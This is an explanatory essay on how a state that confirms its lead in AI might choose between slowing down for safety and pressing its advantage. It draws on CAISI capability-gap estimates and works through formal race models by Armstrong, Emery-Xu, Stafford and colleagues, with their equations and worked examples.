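# Whether a state that confirms its lead in AI slows down for safety or presses its advantage

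## What is a confirmed AI lead, and what could a state do with it?

A country's *lead*, or *margin*, is how much more capable its best AI systems are than its nearest rival's. By most estimates the United States has a lead over China, though people disagree about its size. The competitor in front is the *leader* and the one behind is the *laggard*. A *confirmed lead* is one that policymakers believe in because of evidence. For example, they might combine confidential information from their own AI laboratories with intelligence about the rival.

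Governments are beginning to receive confidential reports from AI laboratories, and officials may soon have to decide how to act on them. If a report shows that their country is seven months ahead, they could let the laboratories continue at full speed, ask for three months of extra safety work, cut off more of the rival's chip supply, or offer the rival a deal. If it shows that they are seven months behind, slowing down looks worse because it widens the gap. It is unclear whether learning of a lead would make a government more careful or more aggressive.

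The size of a lead is hard to measure. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing unit inside the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, estimates it by finding the American model that performs about as well as a given Chinese one and comparing their release dates. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 was similar overall to a model that OpenAI had released in December 2025, which implies an American lead of about six months. In cyber skills it was similar to one that Anthropic had released in February 2026, which implies a lead of about four months. The gap also depends on the test. On a private software test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 percent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, they scored 91.4 and 92.9 percent, a difference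 within the margin of error.

Other estimates fall in the same range. CAISI tested another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4, in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In October, former US national security adviser Jake Sullivan spoke of a gap of about six months, as reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). CAISI would be a natural body to confirm a lead because its mandate, as NIST describes it, covers American and adversary systems and the state of international competition. But public comparisons rest mostly on released models, and laboratories also have unreleased ones. A confidential report could include the home state's unreleased models, but assessing the rival's would still depend on intelligence.

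### Why caution costs speed

A *technology race* is a competition to develop a technology in which the first to succeed gets the largest reward. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) applies this definition to AI companies, and much of its argument carries over to states. Developing AI responsibly means testing systems during development, delaying a system's release until the developer has shown that it is safe, and sometimes dropping a project. This takes money and time that the developer could have used to move faster.

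A laboratory that devotes more of its computing power to safety has less for other uses. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, divides a laboratory's chips among serving customers, capability research and safety research. In Gan's illustrative scenario, a laboratory at full speed puts half of its computing power into capability research and 5 percent into safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, describe safety as a tax on capability.

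The pressure may be weaker than it seems. Askell and colleagues point out that being first is not always an advantage, since a latecomer can learn from the front-runner's research and mistakes. They also note that AI development may have no finish line, in which case competitors race to stay ahead of each other indefinitely.

This kind of race differs from an ordinary contest for a market because a disaster may harm everyone in it. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) gives the example of the 1977–78 influenza epidemic, which genetic evidence suggests came from a research laboratory. The paper's model assumes that a disaster affects all states equally, whichever one caused it.

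This gives each competitor a reason to go faster than the group as a whole would want, because it keeps the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added danger. In Gan's scenario, three competing laboratories need 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Under a common rule that served their joint interest, this would take 69 months. A state can therefore want everyone to slow down but not want to slow down alone. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), an essay on who controls the pace of AI, argues that a company that pauses while others continue may lose its place without making the world safer, and extends the point to countries.

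### Restraint, and three ways of pressing the advantage

*Restraint* means giving up some of the lead by slowing development, spending more on safety, or accepting limits. A government that funds safety research with money that would never have gone into capability has done something useful, but it has not shown restraint in this sense, because it has not given up any of its lead.

Restraint can mean slowing down rather than stopping. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's head, Amodei (2026), called for slower growth in capabilities so that the work of preventing risks has time to keep up. Anthropic is one of the leading American laboratories. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) describe *pacing*, which lies between racing and pausing. A developer that races advances at the maximum rate, one that pauses does not advance at all, and one that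 paces advances capability no faster than safety work.

*Pressing the advantage* covers three kinds of conduct:

- **Speed.** The leader keeps up its pace or raises it. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, took this line in September 2026 when he ruled out a moratorium on the ground that it would cost the United States its edge over China. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported the remark for the Chinese newspaper Global Times.
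- **Denial.** The leader keeps inputs away from the rival. In testimony to the US Senate on behalf of Anthropic, Chhabra (2025) called advanced chips and the tools for making them the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* presents the task for democracies as largely one of not squandering the advantage they have.
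- **Coercion.** The leader uses its position to get something from the rival, by military or diplomatic means.

A state can combine these with restraint. For example, it could slow its own laboratories and tighten export controls at the same time, and the controls would help protect the lead that the slowdown uses up. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, proposes that the United States threaten to throttle China's supplies to get both countries to slow down.

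The rival may not see the restraint in such a package. The Chinese experts whom Qi interviewed saw American calls to slow down and American refusals to stop as two versions of a single policy of containing China. It therefore makes sense to judge a leader's own pace separately from its treatment of the rival.

### Two expectations about the leader

Some people expect a lead to produce caution, because it gives the leader slack. A state that is eight months ahead can spend three months on testing and still finish five months early, but the same testing would put a state with a two-week lead behind. Askell and colleagues observe that in a race without a finish line, a larger gap leaves the front-runner with less reason to trade safety for speed. Narrowing the gap can have the opposite effect. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) formally models developers who buy computing power and divide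 it between performance and safety. In the model, when safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that bring the developers closer together lead them to cut corners on safety.

The laggard's behavior can strengthen the case that a lead gives a state room to slow down. A laggard so far behind that taking risks would hardly improve its chances has little reason to take them, so the leader has less to fear from waiting. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of when states deploy risky technologies, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile does not use the technology unless it catches up. The leader also has the most to lose from a disaster that destroys the prize, because it is closest to winning it.

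Others expect a state with a confirmed lead to press its advantage. The gains from winning may be enormous, and a state confident of getting them may prefer racing to any agreement that would make it share them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025), a paper on coordination failures, acknowledges that this preference can be rational. A lead may also reinforce itself. Askell and colleagues note that if AI progress is very fast, the gaps between developers would probably widen over time, and the leader could use its systems to undermine the others.

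A lead can also run out, which is another reason to use it early. The UK's AI Security Institute measured how far the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones in cyber skills. Anyone can download these open-weight models, and many of them are Chinese. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months by July 2026, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Officials who see figures like these may conclude that if they don't use their advantage this year, they will have lost it by next year.

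A state that wins by hurrying faces the same loss of control over its AI as anyone else, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* also points out. Its victory may not last either, because rivals may copy or steal the winning system. These points are a good reply to the argument for pressing the advantage, but they will persuade only a government that takes the danger seriously.

Much of the disagreement is about how much a state that is already several months ahead gains from another month of lead. If all that matters is reaching some threshold first, a state with a comfortable lead gains almost nothing by going faster and can be careful. But if a ten-month lead gives it more power over its rival than a five-month lead, it keeps benefiting from speed however far ahead it is.

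### The terms of the models

Analysts solve formal models of these races by finding a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing only its own choice. Suppose two states can each be fast or careful, and each does better by being fast whatever the other does. Then the only equilibrium is for both to be fast, even if each would prefer that both were careful. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone, and some games have more than one.

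The *safety level* is the share of possible precautions that a competitor takes, from 0 to 1. In the simplest models, the winner's safety level is also the chance that its technology causes no disaster. A competitor's performance in the race is its capability minus its safety level, so each precaution lowers its chance of winning.

*Enmity* is how much worse a rival's success is for a competitor than its own. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the first formal model of an AI race, gives a competitor's own success the value 1, a disaster the value 0, and a rival's safe success the value 1 minus the enmity. At enmity 0 the competitor does not care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is therefore also the highest risk of disaster that a competitor would accept to win the race itself when the alternative is a safe victory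 for the rival. With an enmity of 0.2, it would accept a risk of up to 20 percent.

*Decisiveness* is how surely a small lead in performance wins the race. When it is low, luck matters more. Emery-Xu and colleagues write it as a number *m* in a formula for the chance of winning:

chance of winning = 1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*))

Here *d* is a state's performance lead over its rival. With a lead of 0.1, the chance of winning is about 52 percent if decisiveness, *m*, is 1 and over 99 percent if *m* is 50. Research on the atomic bomb began with low decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ran from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could tell how much closer an extra year of effort would bring a country to a weapon. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and a head start mattered much more.

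The models also differ in what competitors know about capabilities. Each competitor knows only its own capability under *private information*, and everyone's under *public information*. Armstrong and colleagues add a case in which competitors do not know even their own capability, because they know their resources but not how hard the problem is. Confidential laboratory reports would tend to create another situation, *one-sided knowledge*, in which one government knows the margin and its rival does not.

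### Having a lead and knowing of it

The effect of having a lead is easy to confuse with the effect of learning about it. The first is the difference in behavior between two states that both know where they stand, one far ahead and the other barely ahead. The second is the change in a single state's behavior after it reads the report, with its margin unchanged. Most of the arguments for slack and for pressing are about having a lead, but a government deciding what to do with a laboratory report needs to know the effect of learning about one.

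How evidence of a lead affects officials depends on what they believed beforehand. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) said had "all but erased" the American lead. Government tests reported in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) then found the model significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber skills. An official who had believed the Axios report would have learned that the United States still had a lead, but one who had assumed a gap of a year might have taken the same result as a warning that the lead was smaller.

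States act on how far ahead or behind they believe they are, and they can be badly wrong. In the late 1950s, as Emery-Xu and colleagues recount, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States quickly built its own. In 1961 it learned that it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Germany's wartime atomic bomb project is a similar case. Albert Einstein said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known the Germans would fail.

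In the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues, when both states learn the size of the lead, they compete less if they are far apart, but cut safety drastically to win if they are close. Einstein's remark, which suggests that learning of a lead brings restraint, fits only the first case.

A report can also change how sure officials are of their best guess without changing the guess. Suppose a government thinks it is about six months ahead, but that the lead could be anywhere from zero to twelve months. It cannot safely give up even two months. If the report confirms the six-month lead, the government can give up two months knowing it will probably still be ahead. The same certainty would help a government that wanted to press its advantage, since it would know roughly how long it had before its rival caught up.

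## What does the first formal model say a leader does when it knows its margin?

Armstrong and colleagues wrote *Racing to the Precipice* as a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, and a journal version followed in 2016. In their model, a leader that knows its margin uses it to take safety precautions. It takes full precautions when the margin is wide but very few when it is narrow, so a close race is extremely dangerous. The paper is better known for another result, that disaster becomes more likely the more the competitors know about each other's capabilities. The two results are compatible, though the reason isn't obvious.

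### The rules of the race

In the model, *n* teams, which can be companies or states, compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be any value between 0 and *μ*. Each team then chooses a safety level, *s*, and the team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds its AI first.

Only the winner's safety level affects the chance of a disaster, because the losers never build anything. A success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to everyone else, where *e* is the enmity, and a disaster is worth 0.

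The score subtracts safety from capability, so both are measured in the same unit. One unit is the amount a team's score falls when it goes from no precautions to all of them, so taking a fifth of the possible precautions would use up a lead of 0.2. Applying the model to a lead in months requires knowing how many months full precautions take. A six-month lead is a gap of 0.5 if they take a year, and a gap of 2 if they take three months.

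The number *μ* determines how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. When *μ* is 0.1, the teams hardly differ in capability, and the one that takes the fewest precautions usually wins. When *μ* is 10, skipping precautions rarely changes who wins.

### What the leader does with a known margin

Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the gap between them is Δ. The laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. If the leader's safety is *s* and the laggard stays behind, the laggard's expected payoff is (1 − *e*) × *s*. If the laggard instead cuts its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, it wins, and its expected payoff is just under *s* − Δ. Overtaking therefore pays only if

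*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*) × *s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*

The leader wants to be as safe as possible without giving the laggard a reason to overtake, so it chooses

leader's safety = Δ/*e*, or 1 if Δ/*e* is greater than 1

The risk of disaster is 1 minus this number:

| Gap between leader and laggard | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 | Risk at enmity 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 50% |
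| 0.2 | 80% | 60% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. Staying behind is then worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the laggard. To overtake, the laggard would need a safety level below 0.2, which would make overtaking worth less than 0.2, so it would gain nothing. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, staying behind would be worth 0.3 and overtaking almost 0.4, so the laggard would overtake.

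Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose own model includes this one as a limiting case, also give the laggard's choice, which is a safety level (1 − *e*) times the leader's. For any gap Δ smaller than *e*, the leader is therefore more careful than the laggard by exactly Δ, and the two finish with equal scores, with the leader winning the tie. The leader has used its whole lead for safety. It would like to be safer still, but the laggard has cut its own precautions and would win if the leader added any more.

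When the teams' capabilities are exactly equal and everyone knows it, both drop all precautions and disaster is certain. A tiny cut in safety is enough to win the race, so whatever level one team chooses, the other does better by going slightly below it, until there is nothing left to cut. *Superintelligence 28*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, points out that a team spending nothing on safety is racing to take over a world worth nothing, and would often prefer a smaller chance of winning a more valuable one. In a tie, that preference doesn't stop the undercutting, because each cut needs to be only tiny to win.

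The leader always wins, so its expected payoff equals its safety level. It therefore gains from every increase in its lead until the gap reaches *e*, and nothing from any increase beyond that. This supports the view that a comfortable leader can stop hurrying. A leader with a narrow margin would still gain from widening it, for example by keeping chips from its rival, although no team in the model can do this. The laggard would benefit too if enmity is below 1, because a wider gap makes a disaster less likely.

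The model gives every team the same enmity, but the derivation uses only the laggard's. A leader that greatly fears a disaster might still take an 80 percent risk of one because its rival would hate to lose. So a government that wants to know how much safety its lead allows also has to judge how much its rival would mind coming second.

Conversely, anything that makes losing more bearable lets the leader be safer with the same lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds to the model a promise by every competitor to give away part of the prize if it wins. If the winner must give half to causes that everyone values as much as winning, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.25 in the paper's formula. A leader with a gap of 0.2 would then take a 20 percent risk instead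 of 60 percent.

### Why more information is more dangerous on average

A government reading a laboratory report sees one particular margin. Armstrong and colleagues also calculated how dangerous races are on average, across every combination of capabilities that chance could produce, under three assumptions about what the competitors know.

When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, they all choose the same safety level *s* and each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. But if it would have won anyway, the cut only adds to the risk, which lowers its expected payoff by *ε*/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

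When each team knows only its own capability, more capable teams take more precautions because they are probably ahead. A team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1, where *n* is the number of teams and *e* is the enmity between them. With two teams and an enmity of 1, each team's safety level is half its capability.

When everyone knows everything, the winner's safety is Δ/*e*, with Δ now the gap between the top two teams. Averaging gives these risks:

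| What teams know | Risk of disaster when *μ* is small | Risk of disaster otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 − *μ*/(*en*), if *μ* < *en* | 0 |
| Own capability (private information) | 1 − *nμ*/((*n* + 1)*k*), if *μ* < *k* | *k*ⁿ/((*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |
| All capabilities (public information) | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)), if *μ* < *e* | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) + (*μ* − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/(*e*(*n* + 1)*μ*ⁿ) |

For two teams with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, the risk is 0 with no information, 1/3 with private information and 5/12 with public information. Armstrong and colleagues call this increase in risk an *information hazard*, Bostrom's term for harm that comes from spreading true information.

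But 5/12, or about 42 percent, is an average over very different races. In a quarter of those races, the gap is 1 or more and the leader takes full precautions. In the rest, the risk averages 56 percent.

Suppose the leader's capability is 1.6. If each side knows only its own capability, the leader's safety level is 0.8 and the risk is 20 percent. If both sides then learn that the laggard's capability is 0.4, the gap is 1.2 and the risk falls to zero. If they learn instead that the laggard's capability is 1.4, the gap is 0.2 and the risk rises to 80 percent. The leader therefore acts more safely when it learns that its margin is large, and less safely when it learns that the race is close.

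With these values, public information makes the race safer whenever the laggard has less than half the leader's capability, which is true of exactly half of all races. It still makes races riskier on average, because safety can't go above 1. A leader with a gap of 1.5 is no safer than one with a gap of 1, so widening the gap beyond 1 adds no safety, while any reduction in a smaller gap adds risk. Without this ceiling, average safety would be the same under private and public information.

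People often repeat the result without this qualification. Roussel and colleagues, for example, cite the 2013 model as showing that knowing too much about a rival's progress makes a catastrophe more likely. But in the 2013 model, this knowledge is dangerous only when two states are neck and neck, which is also when the temptation to cut corners peaks in Roussel and colleagues' own model.

The claim that no information is safest holds for all values of *μ* and *e*. *AI race*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's wiki, describes the hazard in those terms, as a move from no information to either private or public information. But the claim is of little use to a government because, as Emery-Xu and colleagues point out, real states have at least some idea of how to build the technology. A state that receives laboratory reports already knows a good deal about its own capability, so the relevant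 comparison is between private and public information.

### When public information is safer

Armstrong and colleagues found an exception to their result. When *μ* and enmity are both low, public information can be safer than private information. For example, with two teams, *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 5/9 (56 percent) with private information and 5/12 (42 percent) with public information. In this race, even the most capable team possible takes only two-thirds of the available precautions if it doesn't know its rival's capability. If both teams know each other's capability, a gap of 0.5 is enough for full safety, and a quarter of races have a gap at least that large.

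According to the formulas, public information is safer for some range of low *μ* at any enmity below 1. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, it is safer for every *μ* up to about 1.67. At an enmity of exactly 1, it is never safer.

When *μ* is high, private information is less risky than public information. A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners on safety if that capability is low, so the winner is careless only if every team is weak. With public information, the top two teams only need to be close for the winner to be careless, which is much more common. At an enmity of 1, raising *μ* from 2 to 4 lowers the risk for two teams from 33 to 8 percent with private information, but only from 42 to 23 percent with public information.

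Nobody has measured *μ* or *e* for the competition between the United States and China, so we can't use the model to tell whether the two would be safer knowing each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues suggest sharing information where capability and enmity are both low and keeping it secret where either is high, but they warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

The number of competitors also matters. With *μ* = 2, an enmity of 1 and public information, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 42 to 67 percent, because the runner-up is usually closer to the leader. If a third competitor is close behind, a government that considers only its margin over one rival could therefore overestimate how cautious it can be and still stay ahead.

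### What the result depends on

Armstrong and colleagues end the abstract of the 2016 journal version by saying that the model points the way to safer development "should these results persist in more realistic models", a condition that the 2013 report did not have. The results depend heavily on several of the model's assumptions.

Emery-Xu and colleagues object that the model makes a strong assumption by having the best performer always win. The leader can give up its entire lead for safety because a tie is good enough. If luck played any part, a leader that did this would lose about half the time to a less careful rival, so it would have to keep some of its lead. The result on information also changes in models with luck, where public information becomes the safer condition when luck matters enough.

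The leader also has to know its margin exactly, and overestimating it is much worse than underestimating it. Suppose enmity is 1 and both sides believe the gap is 0.6. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, and the laggard, expecting to lose, takes no precautions. If the true gap is 0.4, the laggard finishes first and disaster is certain. If the true gap is 0.8, the leader wins but runs a 40 percent risk of disaster when it could have run only 20 percent.

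Each team in the model chooses its safety level once and keeps it, though Armstrong and colleagues imagine teams arriving at these levels gradually, each cutting safety a little in response to the others. A real state could reconsider after every report. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a laboratory might greatly increase its precautions if its leaders came to believe that their current work was dangerous. The reader gave this as a reason to doubt that learning about their own progress makes teams more dangerous.

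Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also point out in *Racing to Ruin* that each side in the 2013 model chooses only once, so neither can slow down, see whether the other follows, and respond. In their model, each of two companies watches whether the other has stopped developing a dangerous technology. If they see this immediately, neither goes past a certain point, but if they find out too slowly, both may race until disaster strikes. Learning what a rival is doing can therefore make a race safer even when learning its capabilities would not.

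Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's victory. Including them would not change the leader's safety, which would stay at Δ, because the laggard has already given up all its precautions at an enmity of 1. A state that hostile might try to sabotage or attack the leader, but the model doesn't include those actions.

A state can have low enmity in this model because it gets on with its rival or because it is very afraid of disaster, so two bitter rivals could behave like friendly ones if both were frightened enough. For example, if a disaster would be ten times as great a loss as a rival's safe victory, enmity is 0.1, and a gap of 0.1 is enough for full safety.

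The model also assumes that making AI safer always reduces its performance. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, whose comments appear in *Superintelligence 28*, doubted this. He suggested that customers may prefer careful companies, and that AI that works closely with people may need to be safe to be useful. To the extent he is right, a leader can take some precautions without losing any of its lead. Brundage thought the model was probably too simple to fit reality well, and valued it mainly for testing assumptions and prompting richer models.

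Finally, all teams in the model get the same kind of information. With public information, the laggard knows how far behind it is, so it doesn't try to overtake a leader that keeps its safety at Δ/*e*. Armstrong and colleagues solved three cases, and none covers a leader that knows the gap when the laggard doesn't.

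## How do luck, hostility and the fear of catastrophe change the leader's choice?

In the 2013 model, a leader that knows its margin chooses a safety level of Δ/*e* and is then certain to win. Later models remove that certainty. The laggard can win by luck, deploy a technology before it understands the risks, or keep racing while the leader pauses.

### When luck can decide the race

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the capabilities, safety levels and payoffs of the 2013 model, but sometimes let the weaker performer win. How often it wins depends on decisiveness, *m*. When *m* is 0, the race is a coin toss, and as *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the 2013 one.

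Decisiveness determines how much a precaution lowers the leader's chance of winning. Suppose a leader is 0.3 ahead and considers giving up its whole lead for safety while its rival changes nothing. Its chance of winning would fall only from 57 to 50 percent if *m* is 1, but from 99.8 to 50 percent if *m* is 20.

This kind of luck played some part in the race for the atomic bomb. In *Information in risky technology races*, a summary of their article, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager point out that Enrico Fermi was the first to use graphite to slow neutrons, although Soviet scientists had already made the discovery and failed to apply it.

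When both states know each other's capabilities and are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(*m* × *e*), up to a maximum of 1. Solving the model for unequal states with an enmity of 1 gives the results below. Each cell shows the leader's safety level, the laggard's safety level and the risk of disaster.

| Gap | *m* = 5 | *m* = 20 | No luck (2013 model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40, 0.40, 60% | 0.10, 0.10, 90% | 0, 0, 100% |
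| 0.2 | 0.48, 0.34, 58% | 0.21, 0.07, 83% | 0.20, 0, 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.64, 0.29, 47% | 0.45, 0.06, 59% | 0.50, 0, 50% |
| 1 | 0.98, 0.25, 17% | 0.91, 0.05, 14% | 1, 0, 0% |

Luck makes a close race safer because cutting corners no longer guarantees victory. It also makes the leader keep part of its lead in reserve. With a gap of 0.5 and an *m* of 5, the leader finishes about 0.16 ahead and wins 69 percent of the time. The leader is still more careful than it would be without luck, because its rival still takes some precautions.

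The laggard becomes less careful as it falls further behind, because when its chance of winning is small, each cut in safety raises that chance by a larger proportion. With a gap of 1 and an *m* of 5, it wins about one race in five while taking only a quarter of the possible precautions. Its victories account for 15 of the 17 percentage points of risk, so a government with a comfortable lead would face more danger from a lucky rival than from its own haste.

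### Why knowing the margin is safer unless the race is decisive

Emery-Xu and colleagues also averaged the risk over all the capabilities that two states might have, in a simulated race with an enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44. Public information was safer than private information when *m* was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Without luck, the 2013 model's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is public or private.

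Public information is dangerous mainly because some states learn that the race is close. But a larger role for luck increases safety most in close races. In the table above, lowering *m* from 20 to 5 raises each state's safety from 0.10 to 0.40 in a tie, but raises the leader's only from 0.91 to 0.98 when the gap is 1. So the main danger of public information shrinks quickly as luck becomes more important.

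Private information creates a different danger, that weak states cut corners because they are probably behind. This danger shrinks more slowly. According to *Information Hazards in AI Races*, an early draft of the article, states with private information never learn that one of them is effectively out of the running, so they keep taking risks even when the returns are poor. Luck also lets the weak and careless state win more often.

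The answer for AI therefore depends on how decisive the race is, which nobody has measured. The draft suggests that decisiveness would be high if developers can reach transformative AI by running known methods on more computing power, because the current gap would then matter a great deal. It would be low if they still have to search for the right algorithms. A confidential laboratory report could change a government's view of both the race's decisiveness and the size of its own lead. If the report showed that extra computing power reliably produced better systems, officials might become less willing to take precautions even if their lead had not changed.

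Emery-Xu and colleagues use the space race to illustrate the effect of a small, public gap. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, the United States learned that it was behind, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to a delayed satellite project. The first American satellite followed four months later. By contrast, South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and didn't set off a race with its rivals. These cases fit the model but don't test it, because the researchers chose them as illustrations and had no measure of decisiveness for either.

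### When the loser can also cause a disaster

So far only the winner's precautions have mattered in the model, but the losing state may also test or deploy dangerous systems during the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore treat overall safety as a weighted average of the two states' safety levels. The winner's level has weight *γ*, between 0.5 and 1, and the loser's has weight 1 − *γ*.

They find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the states know. This is partly because the loser is usually the less careful state, and partly because each state gets less of the benefit of its own precautions and so takes fewer. For example, two equal states with an enmity of 1 and an *m* of 5 each choose a safety level of 0.4 when only the winner's precautions matter, but 0.2 when both states' precautions matter equally.

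A leader can use its margin to be careful, but that margin doesn't protect it from its rival's accidents. This weakens the case that a lead makes a state safe. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that policymakers in this situation should pay more attention to the most capable competitors, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. They also warn against relying too heavily on any one model, including their own.

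### When a laggard gambles

In the models above, being safer always means performing worse. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, a state can also become safer by waiting. Two states learn about a technology over time, moving by chance through three levels of knowledge. In each period, a state can wait or deploy the strongest version it knows how to build. At level 2, it can also deploy a weaker version that it understands better. The stronger version is more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

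Suppose the leader is at level 2 and the laggard is at level 1. The laggard can wait and hope to catch up, or gamble by deploying a technology it barely understands. If it deploys, there might be a 20 percent chance that it wins, a 10 percent chance that it causes a disaster, and a 70 percent chance that nothing happens and the race continues.

Take a laggard that is sure to lose if it waits. On a scale where winning is worth 0, losing −*e* and a disaster −1, waiting is worth −*e*. One gamble, followed by defeat if nothing happens, is worth −0.1 − 0.7*e*. The gamble is therefore better if *e* is above one-third. More generally, this laggard gambles if

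enmity × chance that deployment ends the race > chance that deployment causes a disaster

where the second term counts both victories and disasters. A laggard that might catch up has more reason to wait, so the full model sets a different threshold, but it depends on the same product. Hostility alone is not enough. The laggard must also have a technology good enough to give it a real chance.

If the leader expects the laggard to hold back, the leader either waits or deploys the weaker version. If it expects the laggard to gamble, the leader deploys either the weaker or the strongest version, in part to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

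Enmity can reverse the effect of a gap by leading the laggard to gamble rather than hold back. If the laggard holds back, a gap is safer than a tie, because a laggard that caught up would start deploying too. If it gambles, a tie is safer, because a laggard that catches up can get the same performance from a version it understands better and no longer has to take such a large risk.

In the paper's second proposition, this result requires that the weaker version carry little risk, the strongest version carry a moderate risk, and learning be either slow enough or fast enough. Under those conditions, a gap is riskier than a tie only if the product of enmity and the laggard's technical performance is above a threshold. When that product is very low, neither state deploys anything until one of them reaches level 3, and there is no risk. Numerical calculations suggest that a gap is also riskier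 than a tie in many cases outside these conditions, if enmity and the laggard's performance are high enough.

The abstract of *Safety Not Guaranteed* agrees with the proposition that both high enmity and a capable laggard are required. But it describes this laggard as closer to the leader's capability, which could suggest that the researchers compared gaps of many sizes. The main model has only one gap, and the condition is about how well the laggard's own technology works. The summary in the article by Emery-Xu and colleagues is less accurate because it says that a larger gap raises the risk when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low, without mentioning the laggard's capability. In this model, a bitter enemy with hopeless technology doesn't gamble, so a lead over it still reduces the risk.

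When the model has more than one equilibrium, the researchers base these results on the one with the lowest risk of disaster. Real states might settle on a riskier one.

### How safer technology can lead to bolder use

Making a technology safer can increase the total risk in this model, because states respond by using more powerful versions, which the researchers call *risk compensation*. In one of their examples, enmity is 0.3 and the weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it. If the strongest version's risk is above about 20 percent, nobody uses it before mastering the technology. If its risk is below about 17 percent, the leader and the laggard both immediately deploy the strongest version they have.

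Safety research can raise the total risk substantially. Suppose the two states in the same example are tied at level 2. When the strongest version has a 22 percent risk, both use the weaker one, and the chance that the race ends in disaster is about 9 percent. If safety research cuts the strongest version's risk to 19 percent, both states switch to it, and the chance of disaster rises to about 20 percent. Research would have to cut the strongest version's risk to about 8 percent before the race became safer than it was without the research.

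A leader that uses its lead for safety research might therefore lose some of the benefit by deploying more boldly afterwards. This matters most when hostility is fairly low, because states are then more likely to be holding back their strongest systems. Bitter rivals may already be using theirs, in which case making those systems safer reduces the risk without prompting bolder deployment.

### Buying the laggard's restraint

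A leader could also try to persuade the laggard to stop. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the laggard gives up research on the most powerful form of AI and the leader shares some of its other discoveries. Each time the leader learns something new, it passes on one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either side breaks the pact, both go back to racing.

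When everyday advances in AI aren't very valuable, a laggard that is far enough behind may accept the pact or drop out. When these advances are more valuable and the final prize is large, the pact may work only if the gap is neither too small nor too large. In one worked example, both sides cooperate when the leader is two discoveries ahead. If the leader is only one ahead, the laggard prefers to race. If the leader is three or more ahead, it is so likely to win that it prefers to keep its discoveries to itself.

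Paying the laggard to stop can fail where sharing knowledge works. A paid laggard falls further behind each year until it is no longer a threat and the leader has no reason to keep paying. If the laggard foresees this, it races while it still has a chance, and the agreement may never begin. Sharing knowledge keeps the laggard close enough to punish the leader for cheating.

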